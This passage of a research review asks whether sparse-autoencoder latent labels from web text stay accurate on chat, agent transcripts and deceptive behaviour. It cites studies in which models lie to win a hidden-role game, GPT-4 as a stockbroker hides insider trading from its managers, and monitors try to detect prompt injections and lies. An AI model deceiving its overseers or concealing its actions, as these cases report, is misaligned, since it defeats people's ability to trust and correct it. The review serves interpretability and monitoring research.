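The shares come from crosscoders trained on plenty of templated chat, so they don't show how often latents in a web-trained dictionary fire on control tokens. A crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained without Gemma's template had 265 chat-only latents out of 16,384, a smaller share than the 3,176 out of 73,728. Minder and colleagues think the missing template may be part of the reason, along with the smaller dictionary.

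### A latent for the end of a section

An invented example shows how much the treatment of control tokens can matter. Suppose a latent fires on 0.2 per cent of tokens in web text, 90 per cent of them at the end of a section, and so is labelled "end of a section". A researcher then runs the chat model on 1,000 four-turn conversations containing 400,000 tokens. Of these, 20,000 belong to the template, including 4,000 end-of-turn markers. The latent fires on every end-of-turn marker and on 760 ordinary tokens, nearly all at the ends of sections in long replies.

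| Treatment of control tokens | Firings | Tokens counted | Firing rate | What the latent appears to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | 4,760 | 400,000 | 1.19% | End-of-turn marker |
| Masked | 760 | 380,000 | 0.20% | End of a section |
| Removed | 2,760 | 380,000 | 0.73% | End of any passage |

With control tokens counted, the latent fires at six times its web rate, and 84 per cent of the firing is on a single token. If its strongest examples are all markers, a labelling model will probably describe the marker and not mention sections. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures the share of a latent's total activation that comes from the 30 tokens on which its average activation is highest, a score that would flag this latent. That share exceeded half for between 30 and 78 per cent of the top-ranked latents, depending on the model, layer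 and dataset.

Masking keeps the control tokens in the model's input but leaves them out of the statistics. This discards 84 per cent of the evidence, so the rate and the label match the web results exactly and the label appears to have transferred perfectly. Masking the opening marker makes sense because its very large activation distorts averages, but masking the whole template would also hide 93 per cent of the firing of Minder and colleagues' latent for requests for detail.

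Removing the tokens before the text reaches the model is a different experiment, because it changes the activations as well as the count. In the example, the latent then fires on the last word of half the turns, which adds 2,000 firings. Those firings show how the model processes a conversation without the tokens, which it doesn't normally receive.

None of the three counts shows whether "end of a section" is a good label, since the end of a turn is a kind of section end. It would help to know how strongly the latent fires on the markers. If its activation is always about 12, the latent marks a position and the label is only a little narrow. If its activation is 3 after a question about cheese and 40 after a request to forge a prescription, the latent also carries information about the message, and the label made on web text leaves out what a safety monitor needs. OpenAI's "assistant persona"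 latent is a real example of something similar.

### Same words, different layout

The cleanest way to measure the template's effect is to keep the content fixed and change only the template, the role or the system prompt. Few experiments do this, and those described here mostly measure activations, probes or behaviour rather than labelled latents.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same 150 texts in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, in 25 open-weight models. In 13 of the models, the assistant version stood apart from the other two. In Qwen3.8-27B, it did so at all 64 layers and for all 75 held-out test texts. From the first third of a message to the last, the difference between the assistant version and the other two kept 99 per cent of its size, while the difference between the user and system versions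 halved.

A latent in one of these 13 models could therefore fire on a sentence in the assistant's turn but not on the same sentence in the user's. Li and colleagues didn't use dictionaries, so we don't know how many latents do this. They found that changing eight directions per layer stopped models from identifying their own messages as theirs in all seven set-ups they edited. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, the edits worked mainly at the tokens that close the message, which again suggests that these tokens hold information about the turn.

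Role tags can also have little influence when they conflict with the style of the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) wrapped identical web passages in five kinds of role tag and trained linear probes to tell the roles apart. Because the words were the same in every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The paper then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. They gave the model's reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83 per cent when there were no tags, and 85 per cent when everything was tagged as the user's words. In that last case, they gave the reasoning only a 2 per cent probability of coming from the user.

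The two results are compatible, even though gpt-oss-20b is among the models that recognised their own messages in Li and colleagues' test. A tag can have a measurable effect when the words are identical, and the style of the words can still have a larger one. A latent labelled "the assistant is reasoning" might therefore fire on a user's message that imitates such reasoning. A test on ordinary conversations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the tags and the style nearly always match there.

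The closest test on dictionary latents uses plain text instead of a chat template. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) used 1,000 prompts and 27 dictionaries from eight models to record which latents fired on the same target word before and after a change to the prompt. They calculated the overlap as in Galichin and colleagues' Intersection Ratio, but between two versions of a prompt instead of two models.

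| Change to the prompt | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Format wrapper, such as "Prompt:" in front | 0.381 |
| Unrelated sentence in front | 0.383 |
| Extra punctuation | 0.692 |
| Replacement of a word | 0.776 |

If 100 latents fire each time, an overlap of 0.381 means about 55 are the same. An unrelated sentence has practically the same effect as the wrapper, so the loss may come from any extra text in front of the word rather than from formatting in particular. When Mei and Ma trained safety classifiers on latents from two of the models, changes to the prompt altered 4.2 to 9.5 per cent of the decisions, far less than the change in which latents are active might suggest.

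*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found even less sensitivity in a narrower test. Five small variations in a plain prompt template barely affected the latents that indicated whether a question was answerable. Evidently, a latent can stay useful while many others switch on and off. But none of these variations added role markers or moved the text to another speaker's turn.

The remaining evidence is less direct. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on the same 200 maths questions with and without their chat templates, and all six were less accurate with the template. This shows that the template affects behaviour, but not which latents are involved. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the choice of the pair of contrasting system prompts used to train a probe accounted for 70.6 per cent of the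 variance in probe performance. That figure may not carry over to latents, because a latent's encoder is fixed.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies the purpose of a prompt (testing a model or asking for help) independently of its format (a rigid benchmark layout or casual conversation), so that a probe for one can't succeed merely by detecting the other. A similar design would suit latents well. Researchers could run each message with and without the chat template and in each role, then check the label separately for every combination.

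### Text the model reads and text it writes

Turn structure can also change who writes the text. A labelling pipeline normally runs the model over finished text by other writers, whereas a monitor may have to work on the model's own reply as it appears. The model computes the activation at a given token in the same way in both cases, provided that the preceding tokens are the same, but its replies differ from other writers' text in wording, length and organisation.

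In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (November 2026), Mallagundla and Patel measured how this change affects topic monitors. They had GPT-5.6 Luna write 10,000 synthetic conversations covering seven business topics, such as law, healthcare and customer service, with the topic of each passage marked. They ran these through Gemma 3 1B and 4B and took latents from Google's dictionaries for the last ten layers. They kept 150 of each layer's 16,384 latents and trained small classifiers to predict the topic of every token.

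The classifiers then labelled replies that Gemma wrote itself to 1,000 test prompts. These replies had no marked topics, so Mallagundla and Patel measured purity, the share of tokens assigned to a topic that the prompt had requested. The results for the 4B model depended heavily on how they had chosen the 150 latents:

| Classifier | GPT's replies, most active latents | Gemma's replies, most active latents | Gemma's replies, latents chosen by topic |
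|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.3% | 69.4% | 95.3% |
| Convolutional | 98.1% | 75.8% | 90.4% |
| Transformer | 98.7% | 90.2% | 96.3% |

The "most active" latents are those with the largest total activation over the training text. With these, purity fell by as much as 26.9 points, and by 4.6 to 9.7 points for the 1B model. Mallagundla and Patel fixed this by choosing the latents whose average activation differed most between topics, relative to how much it varied within a topic. They didn't retrain the dictionary or show the classifiers any of Gemma's own writing. Selecting the strongest latents separately at each token also worked, with purity of about 94 per cent for all three classifiers on the 4B model.

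Purity can fall because a classifier makes mistakes or because a reply strays from the request. But straying can't explain most of the drop on the 4B model, since classifiers with better latents reached 90 per cent or more on its replies. More likely, the most active latents respond partly to writing habits, which differ between GPT and Gemma. The study doesn't test that directly.

The classifiers learned from the marked topics and never used the latents' written labels, so their success isn't evidence that the labels stayed accurate. It does suggest that latents chosen for separating the topics of interest are safer to use on a model's own writing than latents chosen for being active. Purity can also miss errors, because a classifier that changes topic a paragraph too late can still score 100 per cent if the prompt asked for both topics.

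## How accurate are labels on text unlike the text they came from?

The concern that labels may not hold on text unlike their source predates sparse autoencoders. The most direct test so far scored the same labels on several kinds of text, and they did about equally well on each. But those labels came from chat, whereas for most public dictionaries the question is whether labels made on pretraining text hold on text such as chat.

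### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model. They ran sentences from four corpora through the model and read the ten that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top examples from a set of Quora questions asked what various songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described dated events, such as an air battle in September 1940, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. A label based on any one of these three corpora would have been wrong for the other two.

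Across the four corpora, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Annotators who didn't know how the team had picked the sentences found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-ten sets for neurons and 82 per cent of those for random directions. They found one in only 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. A clear theme in the top examples was therefore weak evidence that BERT used the neuron for that theme.

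Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mostly geometric explanation. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a subject. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in one region may have nothing in common with the furthest in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concept directions, along which a concept becomes more common from any starting point, from dataset-level directions, which have a meaning only within one corpus's region. The word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's direction for 27 per cent of the neuron and word pairs in the novels and 22.7 per cent in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4 per cent in both.

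The BERT finding predates current dictionaries and isn't evidence about them. Researchers developed dictionaries partly because single neurons respond to unrelated things. A latent is also inactive on most text, whereas every neuron has ten top sentences in every corpus, whether or not they are meaningful. But most labels still come from the text that activates a latent most strongly in one corpus, the practice that misled people about BERT.

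### Too broad or too narrow

If a label is too broad, the latent doesn't fire on some of the text that fits the label, and if it is too narrow, the latent fires on text that the label doesn't cover. The same label can have both faults.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example of the first fault in *SAEExplainer*. A latent at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B had the Neuronpedia label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". They asked a language model to write text that fits this label, and it wrote a sentence about putting a button in an HTML template, on which the latent's activation was 0. Their own label described the Dart programming language, including some of its libraries and how it handles delayed results. Text based on that label produced an activation of 135.5, well above the maximum of 80.6 that the paper lists for the latent. If that maximum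 comes from the public examples, the corpus behind the Neuronpedia label contained little or none of the text that activates the latent most.

Public labels often fail to guide a language model to write text that makes the latent fire. He et al. scored labels on this task at two layers in each of three models. Neuronpedia's default labels scored between 16 and 38 out of 100. Labels from stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 19 and 56. This means much of the problem is the quality of the labelling rather than the latents. Because the test text is new and machine-written, the test is a mild version of the shift from web pages to a model's replies.

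Unlike the usual pipeline, SAEExplainer feeds the latent's direction into a language model, which learns to describe it. Training starts from Neuronpedia labels and then rewards descriptions that lead to text with a high activation. SAEExplainer scored between 27 and 58 on the same measure. But the reward is the highest activation on any of the generated texts, so a label that names one strong trigger does well even if the latent also fires on many other things. This score therefore can't rule out that the Dart label is too narrow.

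Some labels discussed earlier were too narrow. OpenAI's label "instructional explanatory content" didn't cover the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and several core refusal latents in Joad and colleagues' study had descriptions that fit one benchmark but not another.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measure the two faults separately. A language model reads the label and writes a set $P$ of prompts that should activate the latent and a set $B$ of near misses that shouldn't. With $f(x)$ for the latent's strength on a prompt and $\tau$ for a threshold, the two scores are

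$$\mathrm{Act} = \frac{|\{x \in P : f(x) > \tau\}|}{|P|}, \qquad \mathrm{Bnd} = \frac{|\{x \in B : f(x) \le \tau\}|}{|B|}$$

Act falls when a label is too broad, and Bnd falls when it is too narrow. The combined score is their harmonic mean, $2\,\mathrm{Act}\,\mathrm{Bnd}/(\mathrm{Act}+\mathrm{Bnd})$, which is low if either is low.

Suppose the latent above fires on Dart and on half of all similar code in other languages, but on no other code. With the label "coding syntax", perhaps one prompt in ten would activate the latent, and no near misses would, such as a recipe in numbered steps. That gives an Act of 0.1, a Bnd of 1 and a combined score of 0.18. With the label "delayed results in Dart", every prompt would activate the latent. The near misses would be similar code in JavaScript or Kotlin, and half of them would activate it too, giving an Act of 1, a Bnd of 0.5 and a combined score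 of 0.67. An ordinary detection test could give this second label a nearly perfect score, because random web snippets would rarely include such JavaScript or Kotlin code.

Liu and colleagues built an agent that writes a label, checks both scores and revises the label for up to ten rounds. On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, its first labels, based on Neuronpedia's examples, had a combined score of 82.1 per cent, and revision raised this to 91.4. The agent could also write its first labels without a corpus, by placing each candidate token directly after the marker that opens a text and checking whether the latent fired. Those labels scored 72.7 per cent before revision and 88.5 after. These scores are far higher than those for Neuronpedia's default labels in *SAEExplainer*, but the models, labels and tests all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to revision alone.

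Moving from web text to chat could expose both faults. Chat repeats stock phrases, which give an over-broad label many chances to be wrong, and it adds control tokens on which a latent could fire.

### Labels from chat, tested on other text

In December 2025, a team that uses dictionaries to analyse datasets tested fixed labels on new text. The dictionaries came from Goodfire, an interpretability company, which had trained them on LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The labels came from the same conversations. The team applied them, without changes, to 1,000 texts from each of three sources:

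- the Pile
- abstracts of quantitative biology papers
- GPT-5's replies to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare assistants.

For each source, the team sampled 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of the texts. They used a language model to mark which texts fit each latent's label. They then treated each latent as a classifier and compared the texts it fired on with the texts the language model had marked.

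Precision is the share of the texts on which the latent fired that fit the label. Recall is the share of the texts fitting the label on which the latent fired. Low precision means that the label is too narrow, and low recall means that it is too broad. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a label fits 200 of 1,000 texts and the latent fires on 150 texts, 120 of which fit the label, precision is 0.8 (120/150), recall is 0.6 (120/200) and F1 is 0.69.

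For the 70B model, the F1 scores had a similar distribution on all three sources. For the 8B model, they were also stable but varied more between latents. The team concluded that the labels were fairly robust to changes in subject and style, but that improving the scores would take more fundamental changes to dictionaries than training them on a larger model.

F1 depends on how common the subject is as well as on how accurate the label is. Suppose the label in the example fits only 20 of 1,000 texts in a second corpus. If the latent still fires on 60 per cent of the texts that fit and 3.75 per cent of those that don't, it fires on 12 texts that fit and about 37 that don't. Recall is still 0.6, but precision falls to 0.24 and F1 to 0.35, even though the latent responds to each kind of text as it did before. Sampling latents that are active in at least a tenth of the texts limits this problem,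 but it leaves out rare latents, including many that a safety team would care about.

The team drew its latents from those active in each source, so the three sets of scores may describe largely different latents. Similar distributions therefore show that a typical common latent has about as good a label on biology abstracts as on chat replies, but not that any particular label stayed accurate from one source to another.

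The scores also apply to whole texts, so a latent counts as correct if it fires anywhere in a text that fits its label, even on the wrong speaker's words. In a related comparison of datasets, the team told the judge to ignore any mention of an assistant or user in a label. If the F1 test used the same instructions, the label "the user is requesting text summarization" would have counted as correct on any page that asks for a summary, whoever was asking. That rule is sensible for sorting web pages, but it removes the speaker's role from the label, which is the part that the move between web text and chat is most likely to affect.

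The same team also tested the labels in a search experiment, with less encouraging results. Given a description such as "the text is in question-and-answer format", the method finds latents with similar labels and ranks texts by how strongly those latents fire. With the original chat-based labels, it worked better on chat replies, models' written reasoning and the Pile than on other sources. When the team wrote new labels from the Pile and LMSYS, results improved on datasets similar to those two. The team took this as a sign that the method works best on text like that used for labelling.

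The chat-based labels worked unevenly in individual searches on the Pile. The searches were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the matching texts come first in the ranking. For texts in question-and-answer format, the top latent had the label "question-and-answer sequences in dialogue", and the method scored 0.945, against 0.513 for an ordinary search by meaning. For texts containing a question about programming, the top latent's label was "the user is asking for mathematical or programming explanations", and the method scored 0.197, against 0.759 for the ordinary search. Some searches of chat prompts went just as badly, including one for requests to write a story that scored 0.110, so the label's chat origins may not be the reason for the low score on programming questions.

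The results of the two experiments can both be right. The F1 test measures whether a common latent's label roughly fits, while a search has to pick the best latents out of thousands by their labels, so small errors in wording matter more in a search. Looking for latents about a particular danger is more like the search than the F1 test.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have scored unchanged labels from pretraining text on chat, latent by latent, so there is no accuracy figure for the main case in this question. The multi-corpus scores from van der Ben and colleagues cover web text, Wikipedia and code, but no conversations. The work on persona and refusal latents used chat examples to decide what the latents meant, and Mallagundla and Patel's topic monitors didn't use labels.

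The chat-to-web result makes a general collapse less likely, since it shows that labels can hold across a large change of text, but it doesn't settle whether labels made on web text hold on chat. People paste articles, code and homework into conversations, and assistants reply with long explanations, so a labelling model given chat also gets a good deal of text resembling web pages. A labelling model given web pages gets few requests addressed to an assistant and almost no control tokens. Kissane and colleagues' Qwen dictionaries showed a similar asymmetry, in that only the one trained on the Pile lacked a clear latent for refusal. Most web-based labels would therefore probably do moderately well on the topics of conversations and worse on who is asking whom for what.

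### Rewriting the same content

Comparisons between corpora mix changes of subject, style and format. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) avoids this by keeping the content fixed. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and software can convert one into the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases checked by native speakers, and ran them through Gemma 3 27B. For each sentence, the test used latents that had content labels on Neuronpedia and fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. At layer 53, these latents failed to fire on 7.3 per cent of the English paraphrases, 15.4 per cent of the Russian originals, 25.6 per cent of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6 per cent of the same sentences in Cyrillic. At layer 16, the two Serbian rates were almost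 equal, at 20.8 and 21.3 per cent. A latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in every form except Serbian Cyrillic, which the label gives no reason to expect. The English and Russian rates are biased downward because a latent had to fire in both languages to be included. The labels also played little part in the calculation, and the results were almost the same without the filter for content labels. The experiment therefore mainly measures how stable the latents are, and it tests the labels only if the sentences fit them.

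The same design would suit chat and tool formats. Researchers could put one request into a web paragraph, a user's message and a tool's output, and include paraphrases in each format to measure how often a latent stops activating when only the wording changes. Converting a tool call from JSON to XML would be like changing alphabets, since the name and arguments stay the same. Researchers would have to choose latents using some formats and test them on others, as Karne did with languages. They would also need to read activations at a different position from Karne, who used the last token of each sentence. In a chat template the last token is usually a control token, so a comparison there would mix the effect of that token with the format's effect on the words.

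## Do labels hold on agent transcripts and when a model deceives?

Much of an agent transcript consists of file listings, error messages, retrieved web pages and other text not written as conversation, and the agent's actions may be a few short strings of structured data. Most claims about how this affects labels rest on reasoning rather than measurement. The few relevant experiments mainly concern deception and injected instructions, and none scores the labels of individual latents on tool calls.

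### What an agent's work changes

The easiest problem to foresee is technical vocabulary that sounds alarming. In a terminal, `kill 4312` stops a running program. Programmers "inject" one component into another, and a "payload" is often just the data in a message. If a latent labelled "violence and killing" fires on commands like `kill`, an alarm based on it will go off during routine maintenance. But the model may distinguish the two senses well enough that the latent doesn't fire. Han and colleagues' Gemma latent, for example, fired on locks in code but not on the lock of a door. Nobody appears to have counted how often latents with alarming labels fire on harmless commands.

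Tool calls raise a different problem. A transcript can contain a tool description with a sample bank transfer, the agent's actual transfer and a log that repeats it. A latent for bank transfers could reasonably fire on all three, though only the agent's transfer moves money. This concern is also inferred from how transcripts look, not from a measured failure.

There is some evidence that pooling a latent's activity over longer text can hide differences. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* applied a public dictionary to a model that Anthropic had deliberately made deceptive, and found 43 latents whose activity differed between replies that concealed something and replies that confessed it. The difference disappeared when the activity was pooled over whole conversations instead of the assistant's replies alone. The dilution could be much worse in an agent transcript.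 If a latent fires at strength 20 throughout a 50-token reply and nowhere else in a 10,000-token transcript, its average strength is 0.1.

### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, had models play a game in which lying was the easiest way to win. It is based on Secret Hitler, a board game about hidden loyalties. The model reads an invented record of earlier rounds, in which it is the secret leader of the minority faction and wins if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but the model is told that nobody enforces this. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only two trials and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. The prompt told them to play "ruthlessly to win", so the result doesn't show that they would lie unprompted.

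The team then used Goodfire's dictionary to try to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying. They hand-picked more than 100 latents with labels about deception, dishonesty, scheming, concealment, identity and reporting, and turned them down and up in a version of the game about snails and slugs. The model, playing the slug leader, kept claiming to be a snail. By contrast, turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

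An appendix lists a few exceptions. Turning down three latents together sometimes prevented the lie but left the output barely coherent. Turning up the latent labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise hadn't. Turning up a latent with a label about grammar, "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies, which was closer to honesty than anything produced by a single latent with a label about deception.

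Labelling from web text can't fully explain this failure, because Goodfire's dictionary and labels came from chat conversations. Those conversations may still have been the wrong kind, since ordinary chats with an assistant probably contain many discussions of lying but few cases in which the assistant lies to win something.

The experiment also had little chance of detecting a modest effect. The paper describes its samples as small and does not report the number of trials per latent. If turning down a latent reduced the rate of lying from 100 to 80 per cent, five trials would still produce five lies about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

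Even a clear failure would concern what the latents do when forced, not when they fire. Steering with Goodfire's tool adds a multiple of the latent's direction $d$ to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The edit is the same size whether or not the latent was active, so the result can't show whether a latent labelled "deception" fires when the model lies.

### Latents that stayed silent

In a separate test, DeLeeuw and colleagues checked whether latents with deception-related labels fired on deceptive text, using Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries and the labels on Neuronpedia. The text came from their game and from selected insider-trading transcripts of an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 acted as a stockbroker and hid its use of inside information from its managers. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political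 speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire in most of the deceptive examples. Only a latent about secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

This comes closest to testing a web-trained dictionary's labels on agent transcripts, but it has serious gaps. GPT-4 wrote the insider-trading transcripts and Gemma only read them, so the latents that did not fire show how Gemma represents another model's lie, not what happens inside a model while it lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues also report no firing rates or comparison with honest transcripts. The game is about hidden roles, so the secrecy latent might fire just as reliably on honest players.

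The latents' failure to fire in the game is also puzzling, because the standard prompt includes a rule against "deception in official speeches". A latent that tracked only the topic of deception should still fire on that rule. The team may have looked only at the speeches, or the labels may have been inaccurate even for the topic of deception. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

In another test, the team gave 149 insider-trading prompts to Llama 70B and compared latent activity when it made the trade and when it refused. Plots separated the two groups fairly clearly. The top latents in the 8B dictionary had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These labels seem accurate, but they describe trading rather than dishonesty. An order to buy shares has a quantity field and a refusal usually doesn't,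 so the groups could separate without any latent tracking dishonesty. The paper gives no error rate on new prompts.

### Evidence that the labels capture something

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered the same Llama model and got a quite different result. They used latents with labels about deception and role-play, including "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", a latent that had not stopped the lies when steered in *The Secret Agenda*. In each trial they picked two to four of these latents at random and pushed them all down or all up. They tested the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions.

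The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression scored higher in 28 of the 29 categories that allowed a comparison. This is strong evidence that the latents affect the answers. But Berg and colleagues give no score for the unsteered model, so the gap might come entirely from damage done by amplification. They suggest that the latents may belong to a general honesty axis. Amplifying role-play might instead make the model answer in character. A model can also repeat a misconception without deceiving anyone, so TruthfulQA doesn't measure the kind of lying that matters in the game.

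The two steering results are compatible. Averaging over hundreds of questions can show a change in how often a model gives false answers, while the game mostly tested whether steering one latent at a time could reverse a single decision that the prompt strongly encouraged.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the same Llama model in Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to their crewmates. It used an honesty vector instead of labelled latents and applied it only to the impostors. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49 per cent to 95 per cent with one method and 80 per cent with another. Wins are an indirect measure of honesty, though the paper found no measurable loss of ability that would explain the change. Llama therefore seems to have a direction that strongly affects deceptive play, even though DeLeeuw and colleagues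 didn't find one by searching the labels for "deception".

### The topic of deception and the act

A latent can represent deception as a topic, and even push the model towards deceptive writing, without indicating that the model is deceiving anyone. This table shows how an invented latent for the topic would behave:

| Text | About deception? | Is the model deceiving? | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
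| The model summarises a fraud trial | Yes | No | Fires |
| The model explains a card trick | Yes | No | Fires |
| "I am a Snail", from a model playing a snail | No | No | Silent |
| "I am a Snail", from a model playing a slug | No | Yes | Silent |

The latent labeled "deception" would not activate when the model tells a lie in an ordinary sentence with nothing deceptive in its wording. The label would still score well on web pages and ordinary chat, where the latent activates on fraud and trickery but not on recipes. Forcing the latent on could also make the model write like a swindler, because later layers respond to its direction.

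The last two rows contain the same words. A latent could distinguish them only by reflecting the role the model was given much earlier. The 32-token excerpts given to a labelling model would rarely include that role, so such a latent might exist under a label about something else.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a dataset that separates having a deceptive role from making a false statement, either of which a "deception" latent might track. Each example is one player's turn in Among Us, sorted by whether the player is an impostor and whether the public statement contains a falsehood. Crewmates rarely lie, so the team had the same models replay situations with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood. All 1,616 examples of lying crewmates came from these replays. The study trained probes and didn't test labels, but researchers could use its examples to test whether a latent responds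 to the role, the false statement or both.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that agents deceived mainly by being evasive, not by telling outright lies. *Telling FIBS* excludes statements that mislead without asserting anything false. A latent accurately labelled as detecting false statements could therefore still miss much of what deceptive agents do.

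### Reading an agent for injected instructions

Prompt injection is a more practical test for a monitor. An attacker hides an instruction in an email, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent may act on it long after reading it. A dictionary normally encodes each token separately, so a latent that fires on the hidden instruction may no longer be active when the agent acts.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each latent a memory. The decoder works from a running state $s_t$, which moves part of the way towards the latent's current strength $a_t$ at each token:

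$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)(a_t - s_{t-1})$$

Training sets the coefficient $\lambda$ separately for each latent. A value near 0 makes the state follow the current token, while a value near 1 makes it change slowly. Luo and colleagues trained these dictionaries on the Pile, with 16,384 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

They tested them on transcripts from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while attackers try to hijack them. Llama 3.3 70B produced the transcripts, which covered banking, travel and office work, and Gemma processed them as an outside monitor. The team kept only failed attacks, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a malicious transfer. They trained a linear probe at the last token of the untrusted text, then applied it unchanged at positions up to 350 tokens later.

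Ordinary dictionaries and the half of the new latents with the lowest coefficients gave the clearest signal at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy fell towards chance after that. The slowest 1 per cent of latents kept the signal better over the distance, and steering with them had the most consistent effect on Gemma's answer when the team asked whether the transcript contained an injection. This is direct evidence that distance affects the signal, even over 350 tokens, which is short for an agent's work.

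The memory probably explains only part of the result. A latent needs a coefficient of about 0.998 to keep half of its state for 350 tokens. The highest coefficient among the slow Gemma latents that Luo and colleagues list as examples is 0.918, which leaves 1.4 per cent of the state after 50 tokens. Unless the useful latents are much slower than these, they must fire again later in the transcript. Luo and colleagues suggest that both memory and later firing contribute, and that the later firing reflects context that Gemma's activations still carry. The agent's later words could also differ after an attack, for example if it remarks on a suspicious instruction, and excluding successful attacks doesn't remove that difference.

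The experiment didn't use labels. The team had separately asked GPT-4o mini to label latents using Pile text, and the labels for Gemma's slow latents scored 0.79, while those for the fast ones scored 0.89. The sample labels for slow latents cover topics such as cosmology, microbes in alpine soil and ethnic conflict. Nobody has checked whether the labels of the latents that tracked injections would lead a reader to suspect an injection.

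### Why a probe doesn't test the labels

A linear probe on latents computes a weighted sum of their strengths and turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j f_j(x))}}$$

The probe learns the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ from examples marked as attacks or harmless. The formula doesn't use the latents' labels, so shuffling those labels at random among all 16,384 latents wouldn't change any prediction. A probe's success therefore shows that the latents contain useful information, but not that their labels describe it. To test the labels, researchers would have to choose latents by label alone, before looking at any attacks, and then measure how well those latents identify the attacks.

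Probes can also fail when labels aren't involved. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes for lying on Gemma 2 27B, using either the raw activations or 131,072 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary. The training examples covered fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and the tests used other kinds of lie. These are the AUROC scores for the simplest probe, where guessing gives 0.5:

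| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading a user of something false about the model | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The dictionary preserved most of the weak signal in the raw activations but didn't improve it. On the last kind of lie, both probes tended to score lies as more honest than honest replies. A probe trained on a thousand examples didn't generalize from some lies to others, so one latent labelled "deception" seems unlikely to cover them all.

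### Reasoning traces

Agents often write out their reasoning, so labels such as "checking earlier work" would be useful if they were accurate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests whether latents that distinguish reasoning from other text respond to the reasoning itself. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, it starts with the 100 latents whose activity differs most between the two kinds of text.

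The researchers inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents, depending on the combination. For the remaining latents they examined, a language model wrote text without reasoning that made the latent fire, and reworded real reasoning so that the latent stopped firing. No latent met their criteria for tracking reasoning. The criteria are strict, and the researchers had chosen the latents by their activity, so the result doesn't measure how accurate public labels are. But it shows how easily a latent that responds to "wait" could be given a label about reconsidering. That label could be wrong in a coding agent's transcript, where `wait` may be just a shell command.

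The paper also gives a simple mathematical reason why dictionaries would favour such cues. Suppose that reasoning produces one fixed cue of size 1 and a varied component, also of total size 1, spread over 100 directions, so that each direction has a typical size of 0.1. If the dictionary has a latent for every direction and a sparsity penalty of 0.4, the best solution subtracts 0.2 from each size and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue keeps a size of 0.8, while about 95 per cent of the varied directions are set to zero. The calculation describes an idealised dictionary, but the argument should also apply to deception, since lies take many forms and only some share a telltale phrase.

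### Labelled latents on real agent work

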